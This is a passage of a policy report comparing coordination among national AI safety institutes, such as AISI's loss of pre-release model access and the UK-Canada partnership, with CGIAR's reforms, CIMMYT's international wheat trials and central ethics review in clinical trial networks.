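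These are good arguments for a short delay and strict conditions on testers, but weaker ones for excluding AISI until after release. Once a company is selling a model to the public, withholding the same version from a government tester protects very little. The case for withholding is stronger with Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more dangerous work.

Delays in testing also create security risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI's testing before release, which helps protect people including some Americans, has found dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers can fix such faults most easily before millions of people are using the product.

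### Two permissions

AISI can test a new American model before release only if the developer agrees, because no British law requires it to give access. The US government also has to allow the testing, or at least not object. Neither the companies nor the White House office that made the request is a member of the International Network. The United States is a member through the institute at NIST, but its membership did not keep the models available to AISI.

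Agreements with several developers protect a hub if one company withdraws access, but not if Washington restricts them all. The five developers that METR has worked with are all American or have American owners, and the September request reached two of them at once. Suppose a hub had access to all five, and each had a 10% chance of withdrawing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five would do so in the same year is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If there is also a 10% chance that Washington restricts them all that year, the hub's chance of losing all access is a little over 10%.

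A British law could make developers submit their models as a condition of selling them in the UK. This would reduce AISI's dependence on goodwill, but it could not cancel an American export restriction, and a company subject to both might sell its model elsewhere. AISI is not asking for such powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's report, says that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation.

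Thurnherr and colleagues had expected shrinking budgets to create a single point of failure, but in 2026 the White House request, rather than a lack of funding, stopped AISI's testing. If the other members had relied on AISI for access to models, the request would have stopped their testing too.

The Network does not work that way at present. AISI coordinates the Network's discussions of method, which can continue without access to a frontier model. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework. Access to a model on a developer's servers can end within a day, but partners keep the software they already have, so they could go on running Inspect throughout the dispute.

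Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to build on this kind of strength. They suggest that it help make Inspect an industry standard, support British testing firms and lead research on neglected problems such as tracing what agents have done. A foreign government would find it harder to stop this work. But AISI learns what a good tool needs by testing the newest models, so its software and advice would probably get worse if it spent a year without them.

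### Whether another member could have taken over

During the safety pause, the danger of the work made it hard for partners to take over. Australia and the EU's AI Office had run cyber tests alongside the UK in 2025, but those tests used open models attacking practice systems. To take over AISI's highest-risk evaluations in August 2026, either would have needed the developers' permission, a version of the model with some safeguards disabled and a secure place to run it. AISI took about two months to make its own facilities safe enough, even with much of the knowledge and equipment already in place, so a partner starting with less could hardly have finished sooner.

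The access dispute ruled out most of the Network for another reason. While Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, none of the nine members outside the United States could take AISI's place. The American institute was the obvious substitute. If it tested the models and shared its findings, the other members would learn something about them, but they would have only one government's account of its own country's products and no second result to compare it with.

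Independent American evaluators were in a better position than any foreign government. METR got access to Mythos 5.1, but its work on AI research did not replace a cyber evaluation. Some tests also require secret knowledge. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators have special capability and expertise for assessing national security risks. A non-profit might get access to a model that AISI could not, but still lack the information to test it for those risks.

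Replacing one evaluator with another may get harder still. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is developing the model or using it internally. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion, since it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. If Apollo is right, a replacement would need an established place inside the company, which a partner could not arrange during a dispute.

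### The agreement with Canada

On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, the UK and Canada renewed an AI partnership that dates from May 2024. Most of the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) concerns information and standards. The two governments will set up regular exchanges on frontier model capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. They can share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The commitment to joint testing is weaker, since the governments are only "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities".

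In another pause, if Canada's institute had tested a model that AISI could not, it could use the sensitive channel to tell AISI about a dangerous result without publishing it. Staff exchanges might help Canada even more, because it has no documented model runs in the joint exercises. Canadian evaluators who had spent six months running tests at AISI could use that experience at their own institute.

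The agreement gives neither institute access to a model, nor does it commit either one to take over when the other has to stop. Canada would need its own arrangements with the developers before it could serve as a backup, and the White House could block those by making the same request it made about Britain.

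## CGIAR's agricultural research centres and the cost of coordinating them

CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, has spent more than 50 years deciding what its members should do together and what each should do alone. The centres work on crops, livestock, fish, forests, water and food policy for developing countries. Their combined 2024 budget was about $1 billion, according to Fowler and Coffey's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026). CGIAR has moved power to a central body several times, and in 2026 it gave the centres a majority on that body's board. Evaluators reviewed most of these changes, so CGIAR has a far longer documented record of coordination than the International Network.

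### Separate centres, shared donors

The oldest centres predate the network. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up a rice institute in the Philippines in 1960, a maize and wheat centre in Mexico in 1966, and centres for tropical farming in Nigeria and Colombia in 1967. New rice and wheat varieties raised yields quickly, and plans for more research soon cost more than the foundations could afford. In 1971 a wider group of donors, including the World Bank and the American aid agency USAID, began to share the cost.

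According to McCalla's *CGIAR Reform—Why So Difficult?* (2014), the network rested on three principles: independent centres, independent donors and independent scientific advice. Each centre has its own board, managers and policies, and a legal agreement with its host country. Centres have joined, merged and in one case closed, but for most of the period described here there were 15.

A centre has two main kinds of income. Pooled funding (Windows 1 and 2 in CGIAR's terms) goes to the network, which spends it on shared programs. Earmarked funding (Window 3 and bilateral grants) goes from a donor to one centre for a particular project.

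Like CGIAR's centres, AI institutes are independent, but their independence is harder to reduce because most of them are part of a government. CGIAR's donors could press all 15 centres to integrate by offering or withholding money. The International Network's ten members have no comparable group of donors, so the network's hub would have to rely more on persuasion.

### Joint programs on top of the centres

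Over time, more research problems needed the skills of several centres. McCalla counts four occasions when CGIAR came close to reorganising the centres in response. Each time, it left them as they were and added another layer of joint programs or committees.

The Challenge Programs of the 2000s were one of these layers. Each brought several centres together on a shared problem, such as water and food (2002) or climate change and food security (2008). The joint programs took over planning for those topics, but the centres kept their boards, staff and mandates. McCalla thinks this left the real problems untouched: the centres had overlapping mandates, duplicated each other's work and competed for the attention of the same national research systems. However, two of the programs grew into later research programs, which could build on existing work and partnerships.

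Between 2008 and 2011 CGIAR created a Consortium, with a board, a chief executive and an office, and a central Fund where donors could pool their money. From 2011 the centres ran 15 large research programs together. The reformers wanted to replace several thousand separate projects with a few big programs, cut duplication and hold all the centres to the same goals.

*Synthesis of Learning from a Decade of CGIAR Research Programs* (Holderness, Howard and colleagues, 2021) draws on 47 evaluations and reviews, although its description of methods gives the number of documents as 43. CGIAR's own advisory secretariat oversaw the synthesis, but outsiders wrote most of the evaluations. The synthesis team did not check the quality of the evaluations.

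The reviews found that collaboration between centres had become standard. For example, a policy program worked with the crop programs to improve the biological side of its forecasting models, and the crop programs learned to use its economic models. Databases of breeding material became more uniform. Coordination within countries improved much less. CGIAR held national dialogues in more than 20 countries at the start of the second phase in 2017, but the reviews found little evidence that shared planning or field sites followed.

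MOPAN, a group of governments that assesses the international organisations they fund, reached a similar view in its *Organisational Performance Brief* (2020). It credited the research programs with making the centres more cooperative, but thought the work as a whole still too often resembled a collection of individual projects.

### Quality rules without authority

The research programs were responsible for joint results, but each centre remained responsible for checking the quality of its own science. These checks covered research protocols and data handling. Holderness and colleagues found that the centres applied both the checks and their ethics policies unevenly. Host centres with strong research management, such as the food policy institute in Washington, helped to raise standards at other centres. Programs without such a host had to accept whatever their members did.

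In the second phase, two programs used contracts and money to get authority that CGIAR's structure had not given them. The nutrition and health program wrote quality and ethics duties into its contracts with the institutions that ran it, and audited their performance every year. When the policy program paid for research on people from pooled funds, it required an ethics board to approve the research. But a condition attached to pooled funds doesn't cover research that a donor pays for directly, so it protects fewer people as the pool shrinks.

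Each program also depended on a lead centre for accounting, staffing and much of its governance. This meant the programs did not have to build their own administrations, but the lead centre could favour itself. In three of the early programs, evaluators questioned the lead centre's dominance, particularly how transparently it divided the money. CGIAR then gave the programs independent steering committees, which reviewers credited with better cooperation, more trust and more transparent funding. The climate program went further by placing its management unit outside the lead centre and hiring leaders from outside CGIAR.

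Singapore had some of a lead centre's influence in the joint AI testing exercises, but less opportunity to favour itself, because it wasn't dividing a research budget among the other participants. An independent steering committee would be more useful to an AI network once its hub starts handing out money or access to models.

### How earmarked money steered the centres

Pooled funds fell from 35% of the research programs' budgets in 2014 to 22% by the time of the 2020 reviews. Birner and Byerlee had estimated in a 2016 synthesis that cross-centre programs needed at least 30–35%. That estimate may partly reflect past funding levels, since its upper end matches the 2014 share. Even so, the evaluations repeatedly found that the pooled money was too little to keep a program's centres working together.

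In a $100 million program, a 22% pooled share would give the managers direct control of $22 million. The other $78 million would go to projects that donors had agreed with individual centres, and the managers would have to fit these into a common plan afterwards. Some programs had a much smaller pooled share. In the forestry program, it fell from 39% to 10% between the two phases. Cuts and delays in a program on tropical farming systems forced local partners to pay for research in advance, sometimes for long periods, which damaged their relationship with CGIAR.

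Donors had understandable reasons to earmark their funding. They had to show results to their own governments, farm research can take many years to reach farmers, and some donors thought the centres cared too much about publications. But by choosing individual projects, donors also chose much of the research agenda. Holderness and colleagues describe donors who designed projects outside a program and decided both what the centres did and how. This sometimes drew programs away from the activities and countries they had planned. Work that belonged to no single project, such as evaluation and research on gender, suffered when pooled funds ran short.

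The programs that studied whole farming systems had particular trouble attracting earmarked grants. Three of them did not get a second phase, although Holderness and colleagues thought their subject highly relevant to climate change. Too few donors wanted to fund this research, so it lost out without any donor having to veto it.

McCalla argues that good research organisations cannot survive on project money alone. They also need stable core funding for laboratories, managers and other things that projects use but rarely pay for in full. The same is probably true of AI evaluators. A grant to test one model for one risk may not pay for the security staff or test harness that the next evaluation will need, and an evaluator that depends on such grants will tend to study whatever its funders already worry about.

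### One CGIAR

In 2019 the funders and centres agreed on a more ambitious reform called One CGIAR. Earlier reforms had added programs above the centres, but this one changed who controlled the centres' boards. Under the plan described in CGIAR (2020), the centres would remain legally separate, but the same eight to ten people would sit on the central board and hold two-thirds of the votes on every centre's board, enough to outvote the other members. A single executive team would manage the whole network under their direction.

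The reformers had good reasons for wanting faster decisions, fewer duplicated services and more pooled money. MOPAN found that CGIAR had to negotiate decisions among many bodies with their own legal duties and interests, which slowed reform. The 15 centres had made limited use of economies of scale. Each still ran much of its own finance, staffing, audit and monitoring, and the quality of these systems varied. Donors were also moving away from pooled funding. Between 2016 and 2017, CGIAR's total funding fell by 6%, but pooled funding for the research programs and the central office fell by 24%, while bilateral grants rose by 4%.

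Critics thought the reform would give the largest donors too much control. IPES-Food, an international panel of food experts, argued this in *'One CGIAR' with Two Tiers of Influence*, published by IPS in July 2020. It traced the push for integration to some of the biggest funders, including the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and the American and British governments. Only seven of the 22 members of the group managing the transition came from the Global South. The panel also repeated allegations that reformers had promised the centres a bigger budget if they agreed and threatened to cut funding for those that resisted, but it did not name its sources. Two centres, for forestry and agroforestry, voted against the plan.

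In April 2022, 75 agricultural experts sent a letter with similar complaints. Marco Ferroni, who chaired the central board, replied the next day. Both texts appear in the CGIAR High-level Advisory Panel's *On Improving One CGIAR's Strategic Engagement with Partners* (2023). The table lists the main complaints and Ferroni's replies. Funders and some countries of the Global South oversee the network through the System Council.

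| Subject | The experts' charge | Ferroni's reply |
|---|---|---|
| System Council | Only major donors have votes | Eighteen countries of the Global South are represented through five voting constituencies |
| Centre boards | Eight common members have votes on every board, but host countries' representatives do not | The centres themselves endorsed unified governance in December 2019 |
| Host countries | The reform merges the centres' assets and staff without their consent | The centres are not merging, and the reform respects the host agreements |
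| Money | Total funding fell from over $1 billion in 2014 to $780 million in 2020, and the reform brought in no more | Pooled funding rose by 60% for 2022, to more than $300 million |
| Bureaucracy | The new system is top-heavy and scientists don't know whom they report to | In a staff survey, 71% expected the reform to increase CGIAR's impact and 5% did not |

Ferroni was right that the Global South had votes on the System Council. But 18 countries shared five of them, and the Advisory Panel later recommended that CGIAR recognise China, India, Brazil and South Africa as individual partners. Ferroni's reply on money is also fairly well supported. Fowler and Coffey put the flexible share of CGIAR's funds at about a third in 2026. Their figure may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but it suggests that the flexible share has recovered to roughly its 2014 level.

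The reply on bureaucracy was weaker, because a survey showing that staff support a reform's aims does not measure how much time they spend on reports and meetings. The Advisory Panel heard that host countries' voices had become weaker during the reform and that CGIAR was not taking their concerns seriously. This criticism is more credible because the central board had appointed the panel, although one panel member, Yemi Akinbamijo, had also signed the letter. Many of the other signatories had once led centres or national institutes and may have been defending the autonomy they used to have.

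McCalla had blamed the failure of earlier reforms on almost the opposite problem, that the donors and the World Bank were too timid to challenge centres that fiercely protected their independence. McCalla wrote this account as a consultant to the Gates Foundation, which decided not to publish it. The two accounts are compatible because one donor can steer a centre with a large grant, but reorganising all the centres requires many donors to agree and to accept a fight with each centre's board.

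### The centres regain a majority

By April 2022 three of the 15 centres had opted out of One CGIAR, according to the experts' letter. The rest signed CGIAR's *Integration Framework Agreement* (2023) in February 2023. NUFFOODS Spectrum reports that ICRISAT, the centre for dryland crops in India, joined later. A centre's agreement with its host country prevails over the framework agreement where the two conflict. A network of AI institutes would be more constrained, since its members have to obey their own governments whatever the network decides.

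The agreement also called for an independent review of the new governance, which the consultancy Morrow Sodali carried out in 2023. By the end of that year the centres and the System Council had approved a new design, the Integrated Partnership. It describes the centres as a federation and gives them one central board, which CGIAR (2023) calls a "single source of accountability".

In November 2025 the centres asked for a majority on the central board (CGIAR General Assembly of Centers, *Communiqué from the General Assembly of Centers*, 2025). They argued that this would strengthen oversight and reduce transaction costs, partly because the separate assembly in which they had been meeting could then close. The new board took office on 15 June 2026 with 12 centre chairs and six independent members (CGIAR, 2026), which gives the chairs two-thirds of the seats. This reverses the One CGIAR plan,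 which had given members of the central board two-thirds of the votes on each centre's board.

CGIAR's central body still plans research and distributes pooled money. For the 2025–30 research portfolio, responsibility for pooled funds passes from the executive managing director to the chief scientist, then to program directors, to the leaders of each area of work and finally to the centres, according to CGIAR's *Portfolio Narrative* (2025). The new board oversees this chain, and most of its members now come from centres that receive the money. The previous board had been helping to draft a policy on conflicting objectives, according to Merckx's *Report from the Integrated Partnership Board Chair to the System Council* (2026). Merckx, who chaired that board, also warned of "reform fatigue" and wanted CGIAR to agree on a strategy before changing its structure again.

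Fowler and Coffey want to shrink the centre much further. They lead two organisations that campaign for agricultural research, and both have long histories with CGIAR. They would keep a small staff, spread across the centres, to do only what no single centre could reasonably do:

- distribute pooled money and coordinate research on a few shared priorities
- represent CGIAR and give new donors one place to start
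- support meetings of the board and the network
- set common rules for data, intellectual property and genetic resources.

Some argue that reorganisation has achieved little because the centres' incentives still reward competition. There is some evidence for this. Collaboration became routine while the centres were still independent, under research programs that relied mainly on shared work and pooled money. The effect of One CGIAR's common boards is harder to judge because CGIAR changed its research programs, management and funding at about the same time.

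### What coordination cost

Most of the evidence on the cost of coordination is descriptive. Holderness and colleagues report that negotiating many small projects was expensive, and that managers put much effort into revising budgets whenever pooled money arrived late or fell short. Researchers with earmarked grants reported to their own donors first, in each donor's format and on its timetable, and many treated CGIAR's common reporting system as secondary. Donors also imposed a system of milestone reports that wasted time and undermined a better method the programs were already using.

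Pooling donors' money was supposed to reduce the centres' reporting work. For example, a centre with ten grants might write ten reports a year, one for each grant. If all ten donors pooled their money, the centre might write only one. If they kept their separate grants and the network added a joint program, it would write eleven. CGIAR's reforms often had the second result, because donors continued to fund most of the work directly. A hub saves effort only if its members and funders stop doing separately what the hub now does for them.

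Delay in agreeing on a shared rule can also harm the members. The centres were working on a common procedure for reporting ethics and conduct cases centrally and to the funders. CGIAR's central board said that the delay in finishing it was helping to hold up 2024 funding, which put pressure on the centres' operations. By June 2026 the procedure was still not fully in place, and Merckx listed a data-sharing agreement and common definitions among the unfinished parts. A common procedure was worth having because uneven ethics rules had been a weakness of the research programs, but the funding problem affected all the centres, whether or not their own rules were sound.

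Fowler and Coffey say that attempts to fix collaboration have consumed "countless millions of dollars and staff-hours", but they don't give a total, and one would be hard to calculate from CGIAR's accounts. In 2025 CGIAR's evaluation service checked whether the 13 programs in the new portfolio kept the records needed to judge cost-effectiveness. Gullotta (2026) reports in *Domain G—Cost-effectiveness and Efficiency* that the financial data were good enough to show that the programs had accounted for their money. But the data were rarely broken down further than an area of work, a large subdivision of a program, so evaluators could seldom link a cost to an outcome.

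CGIAR's spending is difficult to link to results because pooled and earmarked money often pay for the same result, several programs may contribute to it, and it may appear years after the spending. Gullotta saw progress in late 2025 and early 2026, when some programs began to connect budgets to specific outputs. Still, after half a century of reforms intended partly to save money, CGIAR has little basis for saying which of them did. The AI institutes could avoid this problem by recording staff hours for each joint exercise from now on, which would be much easier than reconstructing the figures later. It is also easier to calculate the cost of an evaluation that lasts weeks than that of a crop variety that takes a decade to reach farmers.

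### Agreeing on data

Researchers can combine results from several centres only if the data use compatible names, units and descriptions. CGIAR had tried to arrange this before, with little success. It reports that participants at its four-day workshop in Mexico in June 2025 blamed a lack of incentives and poor technical preparation. Scientists had also seen data sharing as extra work with no clear benefit to them.

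That explanation fits the way the work is divided. The scientist who cleans and labels a dataset puts in the time and effort, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere who want to reuse it. A central office can write a good standard and still get little data if the people who have to apply it gain nothing by it.

The new scheme requires less of each centre. It defines core variables that every centre should publish in the same form. A centre can add extended variables for its own research, as long as its data still match the core. Suppose the core variables for a crop trial were the crop, the place, the planting date and the yield in tonnes per hectare. A centre that studies drought could add soil moisture at three depths without requiring the others to measure it. Anyone could then compare yields across all the trials, and soil moisture across the trials that recorded it.

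The participants chose to harmonise how centres publish data before trying to change how they collect it. They began with agronomy and socioeconomics, and drafted guidelines on names, descriptions and credit for data producers. To get scientists to take part, they planned for managers to make the guidelines a requirement linked to funding, and for other incentives to encourage voluntary adoption. These measures address the earlier complaints more directly than another technical standard would have.

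Starting with publication makes the scheme easier to adopt, but it limits what the scheme can fix. If one centre weighs its grain wet and another dries it first, both can publish a "yield" in tonnes per hectare, but the figures won't be comparable. The AI institutes dealt with this more directly in their July 2025 cybersecurity tests by agreeing on a common baseline for how to produce the core results as well as how to report them. Such a baseline is harder for farm researchers to achieve because no two fields have the same soil and weather. CGIAR's long-running wheat nurseries, which send the same seed to many sites, come closest to one.

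## Wheat trials with central seed and local fields

CIMMYT, the CGIAR centre for maize and wheat in Mexico, posts identical sets of wheat seed, called nurseries, to researchers around the world, who plant them in their own fields and send back the results. The system grew out of an epidemic of stem rust, a fungal disease that ruined much of the North American wheat crop in the early 1950s. The US Department of Agriculture then organised the first international nursery, in which seven countries tested more than 1,000 wheat lines a year for resistance. Byerlee and Dubin, in *Crop Improvement in the CGIAR as a Global Success Story*, date the first truly international nursery to 1964. Both had decades of ties to the wheat programme, so they know it well but are hardly neutral.

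### From one station to many fields

CIMMYT does the first rounds of selection itself, at an irrigated desert station near Ciudad Obregón in north-western Mexico. Crespo-Herrera, Crossa and colleagues (2021) describe in *Target Population of Environments for Wheat Breeding in India* how CIMMYT narrows some 9,000 new lines a year to 1,000, and then to about 250. Staff can imitate drought, late heat or ideal conditions on a single farm by changing the watering and the sowing date.

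Only lines that do well there go abroad. In the Elite Spring Wheat Yield Trial, a nursery for irrigated land, each cooperator receives 49 lines and adds a local variety as the fiftieth. Every line comes in its own labelled envelope, and CIMMYT supplies a field book for each set. Cooperators plant each line twice and record its performance by a standard protocol.

They otherwise farm in their own way. *Genetic Yield Gains In CIMMYT's International Elite Spring Wheat Yield Trials* (Crespo-Herrera, Crossa and colleagues, 2017) analysed eight years of results, and 74% of the trials had used fertiliser but only 5% fungicide. CIMMYT accepts these differences because a new line has to compete with existing varieties under local conditions. A line that did well only with fungicide would be a poor choice where farmers don't spray.

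In 2022 CIMMYT sent over 2,000 seed sets to more than 300 collaborators in 71 countries, according to its *Plant phenotyping*. The collaborators test about 1,000 new lines a year at over 300 sites. Public research bodies made up 45% of participants in 2021–22, private firms 30% and universities 24%. HeDWIC's *international wheat improvement network iwin* gives a larger figure, around 700 field sites in over 90 countries, perhaps because it includes sites that don't plant a nursery every year.

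CIMMYT pays for breeding, shipping and most of the training, while cooperators pay for planting, managing the plots and recording data. Byerlee and a co-author had earlier estimated that the network produced about $1.5 billion a year in economic benefits between 1965 and 1990, when CIMMYT's wheat programme cost less than $20 million a year on average. This comparison makes the network look more cost-effective than it was, because the $20 million excludes everything the cooperators spent.

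### The missing half

CIMMYT asks only for data in return for the seed, and Crespo-Herrera and colleagues (2017) put the recovery rate for those data at 40–50%. *Genetic Gains for Grain Yield in CIMMYT’s Semi-Arid Wheat Yield Trials* (Crespo-Herrera, Crossa and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar figure for a nursery grown each year at 120 to 150 sites in dry areas.

Some of the returned results are too noisy to use. In the dry-area nursery, 740 locations in 66 countries returned data over 12 years. Crespo-Herrera and colleagues (2018) dropped every trial in which less than 5% of the variation came from differences between the lines, which left 486 trials in 45 countries. If half the sets produced data and two-thirds of those met the 5% cutoff, CIMMYT could use about one set in three. Byerlee and Dubin report usable data from about half of all nurseries, so the dry-area nursery may be worse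 than most, or the 5% cutoff may be stricter than the standard they used.

Neither analysis explains why cooperators fail to report, but they lose little by not reporting. They receive the seed first and can keep it even if they don't report, and they have to do the recording themselves. Some trials presumably fail because of weather, and some breeders may stop taking notes once they have found a line they like. National funding for crop breeding has also declined. The missing half of the trials is therefore unlikely to be random. If poorer stations report less often, breeders will learn least from the pooled results about the places with the fewest resources.

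The cooperators' main reward is the wheat. Of the spring bread wheat varieties that developing countries released between 1991 and 1997, 53% came directly from CIMMYT crosses and another 29% had a CIMMYT parent. Small programmes tend to release CIMMYT's lines unchanged, while stronger ones cross them with local wheat. CIMMYT doesn't release varieties itself, so each country can name the varieties it releases, which Byerlee and Dubin think gave countries a sense of ownership.

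Cooperators also get training. By 2008 more than 1,360 people from 90 countries had taken CIMMYT's field courses, which taught them to take notes in the same way and so made their results easier to compare. The training continues, and Global Agriculture's *Wheat Science Without Borders* (2026) reports on a recent gathering of African breeders that covered digital and genomic tools. The pooled results are a weaker incentive to report, because CIMMYT's *Data Results for International Wheat Nurseries* offers summary tables from 1998 onwards to everyone, including cooperators who never sent anything in.

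CIMMYT has most of the design authority because most of the lines come from its own crosses. But the cooperators control the fields, and they can plant, ignore or rename what they receive. Members of the comparable rice network have more say, since national programmes supply about 70% of the entries in its nurseries. A centre can therefore supply the seed without doing most of the breeding.

Relying on a central seed supply creates a single point of failure. In 1993 CIMMYT sent out no bread wheat nurseries because of concern about Karnal bunt, a disease that seed can carry. It now multiplies seed for the trials in a part of Mexico free of the disease. The trials also suffered from a more gradual loss of funding. The wheat programme's budget halved in real terms between 1980 and 2002, and the number of nurseries fell sharply after 1988.

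### Why one field can mislead

Breeders usually describe the yield of a line at a site as a sum of five parts:

yield = overall mean + line effect + site effect + line-by-site interaction + error

The line effect is how much better or worse a line does on average than the others. The site effect is how good the site is for wheat in general. The interaction is the extra amount a particular line gains or loses at a particular site, and the error is chance variation between plots.

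The invented example in the table has two lines and two sites, with yields in tonnes per hectare and no error.

| Line and site | Overall mean | Line effect | Site effect | Interaction | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A, irrigated | 4.9 | +0.1 | +1.6 | +0.4 | 7.0 |
| Line B, irrigated | 4.9 | −0.1 | +1.6 | −0.4 | 6.0 |
| Line A, hot | 4.9 | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.4 | 3.0 |
| Line B, hot | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.6 | +0.4 | 3.6 |

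Line A yields a tonne more than the other line at the irrigated site and 0.6 tonnes less at the hot one. Without the interaction, A would yield 0.2 tonnes more at both, and a breeder could test at whichever site was cheaper. The site effect is by far the largest in the table, but it doesn't change the ranking because it raises or lowers both lines' yields equally.

The same thing can happen with two AI models and two languages. Suppose model X handles 90% of risky prompts acceptably in English and 60% in Telugu, while model Y handles 84% and 70%. An institute that tested only in English would call X safer, although Y is safer in Telugu and has the better average (77% against 75%). Here the interaction is four percentage points and the model effect is only one. A Telugu speaker can't learn from the average how well either model performs in Telugu, so a network would need to report each language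 separately.

Cooperators plant each line twice because it takes repeated measurements to tell an interaction from chance. In February 2025 the AI institutes ran each prompt only once per language, so a poor result on any single prompt could have come from a weakness in that language or from chance.

### How large the interaction is

Two studies of winter wheat and hybrid breeding, on different continents, give similar estimates of how much the yield differences between lines depend on the environment. *Reciprocal Recurrent Genomic Selection Is Impacted by Genotype-by-Environment Interactions*, which uses German trials, puts the variance (a measure of how widely values are spread) of the interaction between line and environment at 0.81 times the variance between lines. Yields at two of the German sites had a correlation of only 0.09, while another pair reached 0.51. *Developing high-quality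 value-added cereals for organic systems in the US Upper Midwest* attributes 54% of the genetic variance in yield to the lines themselves and 46% to interactions with site and year, a ratio of about 0.85. The largest of those interactions involved line, site and year together, so one season's results can mislead even when the trial is at the right site.

An interaction of that size makes it much better to spread plots over many sites than to add plots at one. Breeders measure the reliability of a trial by its heritability, the share of the variation in the lines' average yields that reflects lasting differences between them:

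H² = G / (G + I/n + E/(n × r))

G, I and E are the variances of the line effect, the interaction and the error; n is the number of sites; and r is the number of plots per line at each site. If G is 1, I is 0.81, as in Germany, and E is assumed to be 1, 20 plots per line at one site give a heritability of 0.54. The same 20 plots spread over ten sites, two per site, give 0.88. Extra plots at one site reduce the effect of the error but not that of the interaction.

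In CIMMYT's own results, rankings changed between countries. A different line came first in India, Pakistan and Egypt in the 2014–15 Elite trial. One line made the top five in all three countries but came first in none. Pakistan and Egypt had only three locations each, and the gaps within their top fives were small enough to be due to chance, so some of the differences in ranking may not be real.

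Rankings also change over time. CGIAR's *Climate change slows wheat breeding progress for yield and wide adaptation* describes an analysis of 38 years of trials, which found that warmer and more erratic weather had increased changes in ranking by as much as 15%.

The Mexican station can replace some of this local testing. *Retrospective Quantitative Genetic Analysis and Genomic Prediction of Global Wheat Yields* compared yields there with yields elsewhere. According to CGIAR's summary, the station's results correlated significantly with those from 65.1% of the Elite trial's sites, and its trials were more precise than the ones abroad. But yields in Mexico predicted yields at five South Asian sites with an average accuracy of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. That is accurate enough to discard thousands of weak lines cheaply, but not to tell a farmer in Bangladesh which of the remaining lines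 to plant.

### Check varieties

CIMMYT replaces most of the lines in a nursery every year, so many lines never grow side by side. To compare them, breeders plant known wheats, called check varieties, alongside the new lines. For example, one new line might yield 6.6 tonnes where the check yields 6.0, while another, in a different country and year, might yield 3.3 where the same check yields 3.0. The raw yields differ by a factor of two, but each line beats the check by 10%.

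This removes the effect of the site but not the check's own interactions. From 2006 to 2014 every Elite trial included Attila, a variety popular in South Asia, and during those years new races of yellow rust overcame its resistance. By the last trial, 12 cooperators in India, Pakistan and Afghanistan were reporting infection levels of 60–100% on Attila. The yield of the best new lines rose by 1.67% a year relative to Attila, but by 0.53% a year relative to the local varieties that cooperators had chosen.

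Attila's decline probably accounts for part of that difference. At hot sites, where yellow rust doesn't occur, the gain was only 0.31% a year against Attila and 1.0% against the local checks. Local checks have the opposite fault, because cooperators replace them with better varieties over time. CIMMYT has since replaced Attila. Its dry-area nursery avoided relying on a single variety by using four long-term checks, with two or three in each year's trial.

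Gerard, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced radiation use efficiency and grain filling rate*, estimated the rate of progress by growing 56 lines from 14 years of Elite trials together in Mexico, under irrigation and free of disease. The gain was 0.96% a year. Two earlier estimates from cooperators' data, both for irrigated sites and measured against Attila, were 0.55% and 1.63%. Gerard and colleagues see their result as support for using the international data, since it falls between the two. But the earlier estimates differ by a factor of about three, and the different periods they cover may not explain all of the difference. The Mexican trial was better controlled, but it could not show how the lines would perform elsewhere.

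An AI network that used an old model as its check could have the same problem CIMMYT had with Attila. If someone discovered a new jailbreak that worked only on the old model, every later model would look better by comparison.

### Seed that cooperators can keep

CIMMYT and the receiving country inspect the seed for disease, and since 2007 it has come with a standard agreement. Recipients can't claim intellectual property rights over the original material, but they can protect varieties they develop from it if they share the benefits. Within those limits, they can multiply the seed, cross it and test it again five years later without asking CIMMYT.

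A partner has much the same freedom with a downloadable AI model, but a hub can't share a closed model or secret test questions so freely. CIMMYT can't take its seed back from a cooperator who never reports. A hub that arranged everyone's access to a closed model could cut off a partner that sent no results, so it would probably get back far more than half of the results. It could also threaten to cut off a partner whose results it disliked.

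## Clinical trial networks and their ethics review, outcome scoring and site inspection

A large clinical trial tests one treatment under one protocol in dozens or hundreds of hospitals. Someone has to decide whether the protocol is ethical, judge what happened to each patient and check that the hospitals did the work properly. Either a central body or the hospitals can do each of these jobs, and researchers have compared the two arrangements for all three. Some of these comparisons were randomised experiments, which are not available for CGIAR's reforms or the wheat trials.

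### One protocol, hundreds of ethics reviews

American rules require an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, to oversee most trials that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds. For decades each hospital used its own board. NIH's *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009) reports that more than 1,700 institutions had enrolled patients in phase III trials coordinated by NIH's National Cancer Institute (NCI). Phase III trials are large trials used to decide whether a new treatment becomes standard care.

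Local boards had the advantage of knowing the state's laws, the hospital's standard consent-form wording and the languages its patients spoke. Hospitals also worried about who would be responsible if they accepted someone else's review and a patient came to harm. Lowell Schnipper, a Harvard professor of medicine who favours central review, heard this objection from university administrators more than any other, according to Relias Media's *NCI's Central IRB saves time, money*.

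But the boards mostly read the same document. *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* points out that a full review at every site can delay a trial and produce consent forms that differ for no ethical reason. *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* notes that a local board can also demand changes to the protocol, which may make one hospital's data hard to compare with another's. A second review might well catch a danger that the first one missed, but a hundredth would mostly duplicate earlier work.

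Small boards were also more expensive per action. Relias Media's *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability* describes a survey of 81 boards at American veterans' hospitals and their affiliates. Boards handling up to 151 actions a year spent $2,781 on each, while those handling more than 1,637 spent $187.

### What the central board saved

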